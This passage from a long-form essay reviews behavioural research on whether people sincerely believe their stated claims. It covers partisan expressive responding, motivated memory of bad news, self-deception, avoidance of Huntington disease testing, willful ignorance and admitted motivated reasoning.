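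Half of the participants had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Of the Trump voters, 41 per cent got this wrong, compared with 8 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 21 per cent of people who had not voted. A Trump voter who had never seen the photographs could make this mistake sincerely, by assuming the bigger crowd was Trump's.

The other half only had to say which photograph showed more people. In this group, 15 per cent of Trump voters gave the wrong answer, compared with 2 per cent of Clinton voters and 3 per cent of non-voters. By party, about 15 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats answered wrongly.

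Congenial inference can't easily explain these answers, because answering required no inference. Some Republicans may have clicked carelessly, but carelessness should be about as common among Democrats, which leaves roughly one Republican in nine who probably chose the wrong photograph on purpose. According to Hannon, the figure was 26 per cent among Trump voters with college degrees, who may have been more likely to recognise the photographs and see what the question was really about.

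Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and again found a difference between the parties, though a smaller one. Dolan's (2024) news report on the replication, *Expressive responding*, says that it had 1,018 participants and that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose the wrong photograph were also more likely to endorse the claim that Obama is the Antichrist. Some people who endorse such claims in surveys may therefore not mean them, although people who answer at random or for fun would also tend to get both questions wrong.

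Some partisans will state a falsehood while looking at photographs that disprove it. But these people were probably lying, so we can learn little from them about people who half-convince themselves. About 85 per cent of Trump voters gave the correct answer, although it did not flatter Trump.

### Bets on a stolen election

After Joe Biden defeated Trump in 2020, many Republicans told pollsters that fraud had decided the result. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) used several methods to test whether these respondents believed it.

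Asking people to set aside their feelings and say what they believed to be true made no difference. Neither did letting them first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision, or that some fraud had taken place, in case they were using the question to express one of those views. Graham and Yair then tried a list experiment, which lets people agree with a statement without revealing it. One group reported how many of four statements about the election they agreed with, and another group did the same for those four plus the claim that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share who agree with the added claim. By this method, 52.7 per cent of Republicans agreed with the fraud claim, compared with 55.0 per cent of those asked directly, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

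To study the belief that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, Graham and Yair let people bet on events that had not happened yet. Paying for the correct answer would not have helped much, because people who thought the election was stolen could guess that university researchers disagreed. That November, Trump and his allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office. About 930 Republicans said who they expected to be president on 21 January, and 26.6 per cent said Trump. They then chose between two tickets for a $100 prize draw, one that could win only if Trump was president on that day and one that could win only if Biden was, and 20.9 per cent chose the Trump ticket. So about a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay seem not to have expected it.

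By July 2021 a rumour was circulating that Trump would return to the presidency before the end of August. Of the Republicans who made a prediction with no money at stake, 14.9 per cent said he would. Of those who chose a ticket for a $500 draw, 14.5 per cent bet that he would.

These bets are good evidence that most of the people who made the predictions were sincere, but the stakes were low. About 1,000 people took the first survey and 4,900 took the second. If all their tickets went into a single draw, each was worth around ten cents, so betting on Trump just to show support cost almost nothing. But Bullock and colleagues' first experiment also used a prize draw, for a $200 gift certificate, and the incentive had a large effect. The few experiments that varied the size of the payment have not convincingly shown that larger payments work better.

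Paying people for accuracy also doesn't reveal which answers are careless. In the second survey, 7.6 per cent of Democrats predicted that Trump would return, though they had no obvious reason to cheer for him. A few may have feared his return, but others probably answered carelessly. If Republicans were equally careless, up to half of the 14.9 per cent who made the same prediction may not have believed the rumour.

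People can sincerely believe something and still have doubts. Of the people who told Graham and Yair that fraud had decided the election, about half were confident and about half thought it only likely. Someone in the second group might accept the claim in a survey but hesitate to risk much on it, even if they don't secretly know it is false.

Other work on the same election suggests the same. For *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025) surveyed the same Americans eight times during and after the campaign. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an announcement from the research centre that Nisbet directs, reports that people did believe the falsehoods.

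### Forecasting the economy

Two recent experiments on the American economy gave very different results. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, asked about 1,000 people in September 2024, when Biden was president, to forecast inflation over the following year. They asked about 1,000 again in March 2025, when Trump was president, and roughly half of these had also taken part the first time. Some participants received a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecasts proved accurate. These are the forecasts, in per cent:

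| Survey | Was the forecast rewarded for accuracy? | Democrats, mean | Republicans, mean | Democrats, median | Republicans, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | No | 2.14 | 7.26 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| September 2024 | Yes | 0.16 | 2.37 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| March 2025 | No | 14.90 | −1.59 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| March 2025 | Yes | 6.32 | −0.55 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Without a reward for accuracy, each party forecast much higher inflation when the other party held the presidency. Rholes and Wabitsch measure this gap as the average distance one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's. With the reward, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 2.2 in the first survey and from 18.2 to 6.1 in the second. They calculate the reduction at about 70 per cent and attribute most of the disagreement to "cheap talk".

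A measure like this depends heavily on extreme answers. In March 2025 the unrewarded Democrats' mean was 14.90 per cent, but half of them forecast 5 per cent or less, so a minority must have given very high figures. The gap between the Democratic and Republican medians fell only from 3.2 points to 2.0. Democrats who forecast very high inflation may have been jeering at Trump, but some of them may have been careless. One reason to suspect carelessness is that in September 2024 the reward lowered independents' mean forecast from 8.44 to 3.41 per cent, even though they had no party to cheer for.

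The difference in how the parties responded to the reward is better evidence of partisan exaggeration. The reward affected Republicans more under Biden and Democrats more under Trump, as one would expect if people exaggerate bad news when the other side is in power. Carelessness alone would not explain why the more responsive party changed with the president.

The other experiment found almost no expressive responding (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). In April and May 2025, Graham recruited more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Without this bonus, Republicans were more positive about the economy than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. With it, the difference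 was 0.38, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions and were more likely to look things up, so they responded to the money, but their answers were about as far apart as before. Graham also asked people to write down their thoughts before answering, and the bonus made little difference to what they wrote. This counts against congenial inference as well as misreporting, because people who had been reasoning one-sidedly should have mentioned more inconvenient facts when they could earn money for being right.

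Both experiments recruited people through the website Prolific, about two months apart at most, in 2025, and both rewarded forecasts of future figures. Rholes and Wabitsch offered more money, and their measure gives more weight to extreme answers. Those differences may explain part of the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly. Graham's result is also compatible with a small effect, since the fall from 0.44 to 0.38, if real, is a reduction of about 14 per cent.

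### What people act on

Paying survey respondents a few dollars for correct answers may not be enough to reveal what they expect. Their behaviour can be more informative if they would lose a great deal by acting on a false belief.

During the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans who underestimated the disease risked their health. In April 2020 Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked people to predict how many cases there would be that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and payment for accuracy did not narrow the gap. The researchers also found, using location data from millions of mobile phones, that people in Republican-voting counties kept less distance from one another, even after allowing for other differences between the counties. Republicans thus seem to have acted on their stated beliefs, although some may instead have kept less distance because they objected to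 restrictions. When people in the same survey predicted how the public would rate Trump's handling of the pandemic, payment did narrow the gap between the parties considerably.

Voting by post provides evidence on the other side. Dolan mentions, in a report on the crowd photographs, that many of Trump's supporters in Florida repeated his warnings that postal voting invited fraud but still voted by post. Researchers knew this from official records of how people voted. A sizeable share of the Republicans who usually voted by post claimed that they usually voted in person. If they had expected fraud to spoil their ballots, they would have had good reason to go to a polling station. They may have thought that fraud happened elsewhere, but they misdescribed their own habits, which they were in a good position to know.

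Researchers can also look for this in household spending, since a family that expects a recession should put off buying a car. Rholes and Wabitsch cite several studies in which partisan optimism or pessimism about the economy affected what people spent, though economists disagree about how strong this effect is. If partisans change their answers after an election but not their spending, their answers are probably a poor guide to what they expect. If their spending changes too, they may be acting on a sincere forecast, or just feeling cheerful because their side won.

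House purchases involve more money, but they can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose two houses are identical except that rising seas threaten one of them, and buyers who accept climate forecasts will pay $40,000 less for it. A buyer who sincerely rejects the forecasts should consider even $10,000 off a bargain. If a buyer says he rejects the forecasts but still insists on the full $40,000, he may privately accept them. But he may only expect other people's fears to lower the price when he sells the house.

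Voting differs from a paid survey because mistaken voters have so little to lose. *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, a blog post about Bullock and colleagues' results, argues that real elections therefore resemble the surveys without payment. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews tested this idea by offering everyone money for correct answers to political questions. Some people were paid if their own answer was right. Others voted in a group and were paid only if most of the group was right, so each person's answer mattered less. The gap between the parties was about 5 points among people who decided alone and about 13 among voters. Voters were also 12 points less likely to give a correct answer that was bad for their party.

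Malka and Adelman conclude that accurate beliefs may do little for democracy even if many partisans hold them. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people's unpaid answers predicted their votes better than their paid answers did. One explanation is that unpaid answers partly express loyalty, and that loyalty also decides most votes. If so, the better prediction isn't evidence of which answer people believe.

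Partisans who accept an unwelcome fact can also keep it from affecting their other opinions. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood showed people figures about whether a policy had worked, and paid some of them to read the figures correctly. When the figures contradicted people's views, payment raised the share of correct readings by an average of 4.6 percentage points across six comparisons. But people who read such figures correctly tended to dismiss the evidence as unreliable. Martin Bisgaard found that partisans often accepted bad economic news under their own party's government and then decided that the government was less responsible for the economy. People protect a claim from a failed test in the same way, by changing an auxiliary assumption, which here is the government's responsibility. A partisan can therefore know the true unemployment rate, and state it for a $2 payment, without changing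 how they vote.

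## What happens to unwelcome results in memory

A pollster who pays people for giving the correct unemployment rate doesn't know whether they ever learned it. Memory experiments avoid this problem because the researcher gives people an unwelcome fact, checks that they have understood it, and asks them about it weeks later.

Suppose Ellen sees a mark of 45 on a biology test, and a month later says she got about 60. Her memory may hold no trace of the 45 (*erasure*), or the mark may still be stored there although she doesn't bring it to mind (*suppression*). An unexpected reward for the right answer can help to tell these apart, because it may prompt Ellen to search for a mark she has been avoiding but can't restore one that is gone.

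She could also predict her next mark accurately without remembering this one correctly, by *correction*. If she knows that she tends to flatter herself, she may go on remembering 60 but lower her estimate when a prediction matters.

### An intelligence test and a month's delay

Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave people bad news about their intelligence. The participants, mainly students in Bonn, solved ten puzzles of a kind psychologists use to measure intelligence. Zimmermann ranked each participant in a group with nine earlier test-takers and asked how likely they thought they were to be in the top half. He then picked three of the nine at random and told the participant whether they ranked above or below each one.

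Because of the random choice, two people with the same rank could get opposite news. Zimmermann could therefore compare people of equal ability, which rules out the explanation that people who do badly on the test also have worse memories. He counted two or three favourable comparisons as good news, and one or none as bad. Participants had to repeat the result on the next screen. All but one person in the group whose memory he later tested still remembered it correctly about 20 minutes afterwards.

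Some participants estimated their chances again the same day, and others did so a month later, without warning. A separate group came back after a month to say how many of the three comparisons had been favourable, for a reward of €2 or, in a later version, €50.

| Outcome | After good news | After bad news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in estimated chance of being in the top half, same day | +10.8 points | −14.2 points |
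| The same, a month later, without warning | +11.1 points | −3.8 points |
| The same, a month later, with warning | +12.8 points | −15.8 points |
| Correct recall after a month, for €2 | 91% | 50% |
| Correct recall after a month, for €50 | 85% | 77% |

Zimmermann found little sign that people at first gave the bad news less weight than good news. A month later, most of the bad news's effect had gone, while good news kept its effect. People who had received no news gave almost exactly the same average estimate after a month as before, so confidence does not simply rise with time. The recall figures suggest why the bad news lost its effect, and they support the assumption about memory in Bénabou and Tirole's theory of confidence.

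People who had received bad news also remembered less about the test itself. Before asking about the result, Zimmermann asked participants to describe as many parts of the first session as they could. Two of the six parts concerned the intelligence test. People with good news described 1.3 of these on average and people with bad news fewer than 0.8, but the two groups remembered the unrelated parts about equally well. Zimmermann's explanation is that thinking about the test would bring back the result, so people who want to avoid remembering the result have to avoid thinking about the test too.

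In the version with a warning, participants learned straight after the feedback that they would have to judge their rank in a month, and that precision would be important. Bad news then kept its full effect. Participants may have gone over the result in their heads or written it down. People can evidently hold on to bad news when they expect to need it, but we can't tell from this whether participants who had no warning still had the result in memory.

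### What €50 bought back

The €50 reward is the better test, because it came as a surprise a month after the feedback. It raised correct recall of bad news by 27 percentage points and did not improve recall of good news. Zimmermann concluded that people had suppressed the bad news, not erased it.

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the increase. With €2 at stake, a quarter of the people who had received bad news chose the answer "I don't recall", which paid nothing. If all of them had instead picked one of the four answers at random, a quarter would have been right, adding about 6 percentage points. If they had remembered only that the news was bad, and guessed between one favourable comparison and none, half would have been right, adding about 12.

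Zimmermann also treats "I don't recall" as itself a sign of suppression, since someone who has lost the memory has no reason not to guess. To test this, he asked 45 people which of four numbers they had seen on a list. Slightly more than half answered correctly, and only one chose "I don't recall". This suggests that people who have merely forgotten something usually guess, but a wrong guess about a number is not embarrassing. A person may dislike guessing how she did on an intelligence test even if she has no idea.

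Zimmermann did not assign people to the two rewards at random, which weakens the €50 result. He tested the €2 group in early 2016 and the €50 group in October 2017. The two groups remembered good news about equally well, so the €50 group probably didn't just have better memories, but the €2 group may have been unusually bad at recalling bad news. When Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, repeated the €2 version in Lyon, 75 per cent of people recalled bad news correctly, almost as many as in Bonn for €50. If that is the normal rate for €2, the larger reward raised recall of bad news by much less than 27 points.

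Even if the bad news was still in memory, it had too little influence to be much of a retained model. People who had received no warning had mostly returned to their earlier confidence, although they could earn up to €2 for an accurate estimate. Many of them could still recall the result if they had a reason to.

### How far selective recall holds up

Prati and Saucet tested whether people remember good news better simply because they are in a good mood. Cheerful people recall pleasant things more easily, and students tend to be fairly cheerful. Before asking 294 people in Lyon about their results, they showed some of them scenes from comedies, others neutral scenes, and the rest scenes from *Schindler's List* and *American History X*. They also ran a shorter version online with 753 Americans, who came back after about ten days.

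Overall, 86 per cent of people in Lyon recalled good news correctly and 75 per cent recalled bad news correctly. In the American survey, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent. Mood made no detectable difference. People who had just watched the distressing films still remembered good news better, by 88 per cent to 78. That group had about 100 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Among Americans with below-average mood, the figures were 74 and 63 per cent.

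The effect is real but probably smaller than the original experiment suggested. The gap was 41 points in that experiment but about 10 in the replications, where most people recalled even bad news correctly.

*Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review by Amelio and Zimmermann (2022), describes similar patterns that economists have found elsewhere. Store managers remember good performance rankings precisely but make more mistakes about bad ones. Teenagers remember their mathematics grades as better than they were. These studies are weaker evidence than the experiments because rankings and grades are not assigned at random. Also, a manager in the bottom fifth can only misremember his ranking as better than it was, so even random mistakes would be in his favour.

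People sometimes remember flattering events that never happened. Months after people took an intelligence test, Chew and colleagues showed them six puzzles, two of which had not been in the test. People tended to remember solving puzzles that they had failed or had never seen. These false memories are harder to explain by suppression alone, because keeping a failure out of mind does not create a memory of success.

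Paying people to remember accurately has had mixed results for other unwelcome memories. Gödker and colleagues had people invest in a risky asset and then watch its returns. Investors later remembered too many of the gains, but a much larger reward for accuracy removed this bias on average. Müller used a survey in Kenya that had recorded how many children people wanted. About ten years later, they had on average had more children than they wanted, and they overestimated the number they had originally given. Payment improved their memory for neutral questions but not for this one. In an experiment by Saucet and Villeval, people chose between fair and selfish ways of dividing money with a stranger, and eight minutes later tried to recall how much the stranger would have got. Payment improved recall only among those who had chosen fairly.

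When paying people for accuracy doesn't improve their recall, the memory may be lost, but the reward may also be too small. Or the person may never have stored the fact properly. Someone who has decided to keep most of the money, for example, may give little attention to how much the stranger gets. People may also infer an answer instead of trying to remember it. A Kenyan mother of five, asked what she said in a survey ten years earlier, may work out how many children she must have wanted from the family she has now.

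### Forgetting without meaning to

Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, found that people can end up with flattering memories without trying to suppress or forget anything. He asked people to list courses they had done well or badly in at school or college. They then discussed either three successes or three failures, chosen at random, with a chatbot. A week later they recalled 72 per cent of the courses they had discussed and 46 per cent of the others.

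They did not allow for this when they judged how many of the listed courses had been successes. Those who had talked about successes put the share at 62 per cent, and those who had talked about failures put it at 45 per cent, even though they could earn money for accuracy and knew how Conlon had selected the topics. When he asked which they would prefer to discuss, 45 per cent chose successes and 10 per cent chose failures. Many said they enjoyed thinking about their successes. Conlon had told half of them that they would later be paid for accurate beliefs about the courses, but hardly any of these people mentioned that their choice might affect their memory.

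Mele's example of Beth, who looks at photographs of her late father for comfort and comes to believe that she was his favourite, works in the same way. A wish is still involved, but for pleasant thoughts rather than for a false belief. Conlon's account could also explain most of Zimmermann's results. People who did badly on an intelligence test would rather think about something else, so a month later they remember both the result and the test less well. If a warning gives them a reason to go over the result, they remember it.

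On this account, the effect of the €50 reward shows that people can remember bad news if they try hard enough, but it doesn't show that they had been trying to forget it. Conlon makes this point about incentives in general. To actively keep her mark out of mind, Ellen would need some idea of what to avoid. But if she has only thought about it less often than about her better marks, she may not suspect that anything is missing.

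### Flattering memories and realistic forecasts

A high-stakes decision can make people's forecasts accurate while their memories remain flattering. Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, studied students in the Chinese city of Baoding who had to choose a high school before they knew their entrance-exam scores. Only about 30 per cent get into the best schools, which are practically the only route to college, and each student can apply to only one of these schools. A student who overestimates her score may be rejected, and one who underestimates it may settle for a worse school than she could have entered. Students receive the answers and marking scheme a week before they choose, to help them estimate their scores.

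On the day they submitted their choices, 302 students told Liu and Wang what they thought they had scored in the entrance exam. They also tried to recall, without checking, their scores in a mock exam taken about a month before it. They had once known these scores exactly, but on average they remembered them as 0.1 standard deviations too high. Fifty-nine per cent of students remembered a total that was too high, and 35 per cent remembered one that was too low.

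Their estimates for the entrance exam showed no such bias. The average was 0.04 standard deviations too low, which could be due to chance, and about as many students guessed too high as too low. A group of 51 experts, mostly Chinese economists who knew the system, had predicted that students would overestimate by 0.13. Liu and Wang calculate that 10 per cent of students would have aimed too high if they had applied on the basis of their estimates, compared with 25 per cent if those estimates had been as inflated as the memories.

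The students' estimates mostly followed the mock scores they remembered rather than their true ones, which is evidence against the idea that they had kept the true scores in mind all along and used them when it mattered. In Liu and Wang's figures for mathematics, the remembered score had a weight of 0.42 in the estimate and the true score a weight of 0.015. So if two girls both remember getting 90 in the mathematics mock, one correctly and the other after really getting 80, and they then do equally well in the entrance exam, they would make almost the same estimate. The clearest exception was history and politics, where the remembered and true scores counted about equally.

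Liu and Wang think the students reached realistic estimates by correcting for their own optimism. Their estimates were on average 0.12 standard deviations lower than their remembered scores and exam performance implied. The reduction was larger among students who were less sure of their scores, and absent among the top tenth, who were almost certain of a place and had little to lose by flattering themselves. On this interpretation, students sense that they are usually too optimistic and lower their estimates to compensate, but don't know that their memories are the cause.

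Liu and Wang call the evidence for this last step suggestive. They inferred the correction from the part of the estimates that nothing else explained, and did not observe anyone making it. The correction also looks too big. The remembered score had a weight of between 0.25 and 0.6, depending on the subject, so a memory 0.1 too high should have raised the estimate by only 0.03 to 0.06. Some of the reduction may come from something else, such as students marking their own essays harshly.

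Liu and Wang also asked about the mock exam after students had made their estimates, so expecting a high score may be at least part of why some students remembered the mock as better. Either way, there is little sign of a hidden accurate memory. A forecast that becomes realistic when the stakes rise is therefore weak evidence that the person knew the facts beforehand.

### Marks earned with an answer key

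People can also misjudge themselves while remembering the relevant fact. Chance, Norton, Gino and Ariely first reported in 2011 that people who had taken a test with the answers printed on it overestimated their next score. According to their 2015 follow-up, *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception*, people in one of the 2011 experiments could earn money for accurate predictions as well as for correct answers, and still overpredicted when it cost them money.

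In the follow-up, 71 people took four tests, and their scores and predictions show how large the mistake was. On the first test, people who had the answers reported an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for those who did not. They then predicted 6.3 for the second test, while the other group predicted 5.5. The answers had added 3.4 marks to their first score but only 0.8 to their prediction, so they discounted about three-quarters of the help and credited themselves with the rest.

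The participants all remembered the answer key they had used a few minutes earlier, but the mistake was in judging how much it had helped. A wish to be clever could cause that, but so could hindsight bias, the common illusion of having known an answer all along after seeing it. The follow-up offers some evidence for the wish. People who scored high on a questionnaire for flattering self-deception made most of the overpredictions, while their scores for wanting to impress others made no difference.

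These people still made the mistake when they were paid for accuracy, which suggests that they were not hiding a better estimate. National Geographic's *People don’t know when they’re lying to themselves* reports that people do not realise they can fool themselves in this way. If so, they lack the suspicion that apparently led the students in Baoding to lower their estimates.

Independent replications are also desirable because Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, has been accused of falsifying data in other research. She denies the accusations. Many Co-Authors, a project in which her collaborators record who collected the data for their joint studies, includes the 2015 paper, but its inclusion is not evidence that anything is wrong with it.

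The illusion wore off during the follow-up, as the average overprediction fell from 1.3 marks on the second test to 0.4 on the fourth. But this happened within an hour, so people had little time to forget their disappointing results. In a second study, people who had come to see their ability more realistically became overconfident again when they got another chance to cheat.

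## Knowledge shown by avoidance, admission and involuntary signs

Ellen still hasn't opened her teacher's email about her performance, so she has no memory of her mark to lose, or to recover when offered a reward. But leaving the email unopened may show that she suspects what is in it. People can also reveal what they know by admitting it, answering on someone else's behalf, or reacting in ways they don't control.

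### A test that few people take

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50 and causes death about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and everyone who inherits it eventually falls ill. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show whether a person has the gene. There is no cure, but knowing the result would help people plan, for example by deciding when to retire.

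Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it. Only 7 per cent took the test over about ten years. Every nine months or so, an investigator examined each person for early signs of the disease and rated how likely they were to have it, without telling them the rating. The participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene.

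People with few signs of the disease put their chance of having it at about 40 per cent on average, slightly below the true figure. As the signs became more severe, the true figure approached 100 per cent, but the average estimate rose only to just over 50. Even when the investigator was at least 99 per cent sure that an untested person had the disease, the average estimate was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent of these people said there was no chance they had it.

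Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not. Untested people mostly retired at the same rate as those without the gene, although those with the most severe symptoms showed some sign of retiring earlier. They also resembled people without the gene in other ways, such as how often they divorced or made major changes to their finances.

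Someone who says she has a 50 per cent chance of a fatal disease, but plans as if she had no risk, says something more accurate than what she acts on. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a retained model.

Their decisions about testing fit the facts better. People with more severe signs were more likely to take the test, and often did so after their symptoms had worsened. Oster and colleagues explain this with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people choose optimistic beliefs because they enjoy them. Suppose a woman values a healthy life, properly planned, at 100 units. If she turns out to have the gene after planning for a healthy life, she loses 60 units. In the meantime, believing that she is healthy gives her 50 units of pleasure. If the test brings bad news, it takes away the pleasure but saves her from the bad plans. When her true chance of having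 the gene is p, the test is worth

60p − 50p = 10p.

If arranging the test is a nuisance worth 5 units, she will take it only when her risk is above 50 per cent. She becomes more willing to take it as her risk rises, because her false hope is more likely to lead to bad plans. With these figures, the formula holds up to a risk of about 83 per cent, above which she would plan for illness even without a test.

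Like the optimistic ice-cream seller, she need not have the true figure stored anywhere in her mind. Oster and colleagues suggest that she may simply ignore worrying signs. Testing could also rise with risk for more ordinary reasons, such as a brother noticing her unsteady walk and telling her to see a doctor.

The optimism may be partly a symptom, because Huntington disease can reduce people's awareness of their own impairments. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses these results. A related worry is that the disease had confused people too much to answer properly. Oster and colleagues reply that even people with mild signs barely raised their estimates.

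People can avoid this test without having hidden knowledge. Everyone in the study knew that they might have the gene and that the test would show whether they did, and most openly admitted a substantial suspicion that they had it. Avoidance is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge when good and bad news look the same from the outside. If Ellen's teacher sent her twenty messages with the same heading, ten with good marks and ten with bad ones, and she left only the bad ones unopened, she must have some source of information other than the heading.

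In practice, people usually have a cue. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi reported in 2009 that investors check their portfolios less often after the stock market falls. They know from the news that they have probably lost money, but not how much. Ellen is in a similar position. The email's heading told her what it was about, and a vague memory of struggling in the test would be enough to make her dread it.

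### Choosing not to know who pays

People also avoid finding out how their choices affect others. Dana, Weber and Kuang studied this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) with a choice between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and option B gave her $5. In one version, her partner got $1 if she chose A and $5 if she chose B, so taking the extra dollar cost the partner $4. In the other version, the partner's payments were swapped, so A was better for both of them.

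When choosers knew that they were in the first version, 74 per cent gave up the dollar. A second group didn't know which version they were in but could find out for free by clicking a button. In this group, 44 per cent didn't click, and only 37 per cent of those who were in the first version gave up the dollar.

Some people may not have clicked simply because it took a little effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore made both options equally easy. Each chooser had to open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the partner's payments. About half still chose not to know, and all of them then took the $6. Only 27 people made choices in this experiment, but Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, later combined the results of 22 studies with 6,531 participants.

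| Study | Generous when told the consequences | Generous when they could avoid knowing | Chose not to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Dana and colleagues | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Vu and colleagues | 55% | 39% | 40% |

It is harder to show that people stay ignorant to have an excuse. Linh Vu and Margarita Leib, who worked on the meta-analysis, report in Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* that people who asked for the information were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received it automatically. They argue that confusion, laziness or indifference alone would not have produced this difference.

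Confusion can't explain why people who looked were more generous than those who didn't, because people who missed the button by accident should be no more selfish than anyone else. But indifference could explain it, because people who don't care about their partners have no reason to look, so those who do look will be unusually generous. The drop in generosity from 55 to 39 per cent is better evidence that people used ignorance as an excuse. An indifferent person would take the $6 whether or not she knew the consequences, so the drop must come from people who would have been generous if someone had told them the consequences.

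Some of those people may only have been inattentive. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who remained ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies, and that small changes in design can have large effects. In an experiment Grossman published in 2014, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when they would learn the truth unless they declined. But inattention would not explain why people are more willing to look when the information is unlikely to make them feel obliged to do anything.

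Even people who avoided the information on purpose did not secretly know how their choice affected their partner. Chance decided which version they were in, so they could know only that taking the $6 had an even chance of harming the other person. But they did seem to know that they would find it harder to take the money if they learned that it did harm.

### Admitting that a belief goes beyond the evidence

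People sometimes admit that they believe more than the evidence supports. This should be rare if Kunda and others are right that people can believe what they want only while they think they are being objective. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, argue that beliefs people think are morally good to hold are an exception.

The researchers first asked 347 people in the United States about claims such as "God exists" and "People have free will". Participants said whether they believed each claim and, separately, how well their evidence supported it. To answer the second question, some imagined presenting all their evidence to a perfectly logical and open-minded listener and estimated how likely the listener would think the claim was. This listener closely resembles the dispassionate observer in Kunda's theory. Participants also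 said whether believing the claim would make them, for instance, a better friend or a more useful member of society.

Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people believed a claim 90 per cent of the time when they thought their evidence favoured it, but only 17 per cent of the time when they thought it did not. The second figure rose to 43 per cent among the fifth of answers in which people saw the most moral value in believing. In these cases they also tended to feel justified, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7. After allowing for moral value, Cusimano and Lombrozo found no such advantage for beliefs that would only make people's lives easier or make them more popular.

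Some of these people were admitting very little, because Cusimano and Lombrozo counted evidence as not favouring a claim even if the person thought it was evenly balanced. For example, someone who says she believes in God but finds the arguments for and against equally good has not said that God probably doesn't exist.

The next experiments tested whether people notice a moral influence on their reasoning as it happens. Cusimano and Lombrozo had 1,070 people each read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston, Texas. The studies used similar methods, but the first found that customers from ethnic minorities left smaller tips than white customers, and the second found no difference. People who knew the first study's methods and result rated its quality at 3.49 out of 7, compared with 3.84 among people who knew only its methods and aims. Knowing the second study's result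 barely changed its rating.

Participants then rated how much their judgement of the study had been influenced by the idea that it is disrespectful to form beliefs about people's tipping based on their race. Those who had read about the racial difference averaged 4.24 out of 7, and those who had read that there was no difference averaged 3.40. Across all groups, 74 per cent said the idea had influenced them by the right amount.

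A further experiment with 700 people addressed the objection that participants might have rejected the finding of a racial difference in tipping because they already believed the opposite. Before reading anything, participants guessed how much Black and white customers tipped, and on average they guessed that Black customers tipped slightly less. Only 53 per cent accepted the study that found this, while 70 per cent accepted the study that found no difference. People usually think others are more biased than themselves, but those who did not accept the racial difference thought a concern for respect had influenced them about as much as it had influenced everyone else.

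Participants may have inferred this influence afterwards instead of observing it. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, a person who has just rejected a study can ask herself what would make someone reject it, and concern about disrespect is an obvious answer. Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people did not report more influence from a similar concern about judging by sex, which was irrelevant to the results. This shows that they were not just claiming every admirable motive, but someone making a sensible guess would also have left out the concern about sex.

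A participant can admit that respect affected her judgement without thinking that Black customers tip less. She may only want stronger evidence before she accepts a claim that could do harm, as a doctor might before telling a patient that he is dying. In the experiment with 700 people, some of those who did not accept a finding were withholding judgement, so not accepting it did not necessarily mean holding a false belief that could conflict with a more accurate one.

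Cusimano and Lombrozo studied this kind of caution with 800 people, who read about research on puberty-suppressing drugs for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Some participants worried more that teenagers would receive treatment and regret it, and others that teenagers who needed it would never get it. Each concern made people more willing to accept findings that fitted it, even after accounting for their earlier opinions. Both groups tended to recognise this influence, and over three-quarters of participants thought they had given each concern the right weight. Telling either group about its bias would therefore probably not change many minds.

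### Giving in to an intuition

In 2016, Jane Risen, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, described a different kind of admission, in which people recognise that an intuition is wrong but decide to let it stand. She called this *acquiescence*. Many psychologists had assumed that people who notice such an error will correct it, but Risen argued that detecting and correcting it are separate steps. A football fan may know that his shirt can't affect a televised match and still refuse to change it at half-time.

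In one experiment that supports this view, Veronika Denes-Raj and Seymour Epstein offered people a prize for drawing a red jelly bean, either from a small bowl with 1 red bean in 10 or from a large bowl with, for example, 9 in 100. Many chose the large bowl, and some said they knew the odds were worse but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

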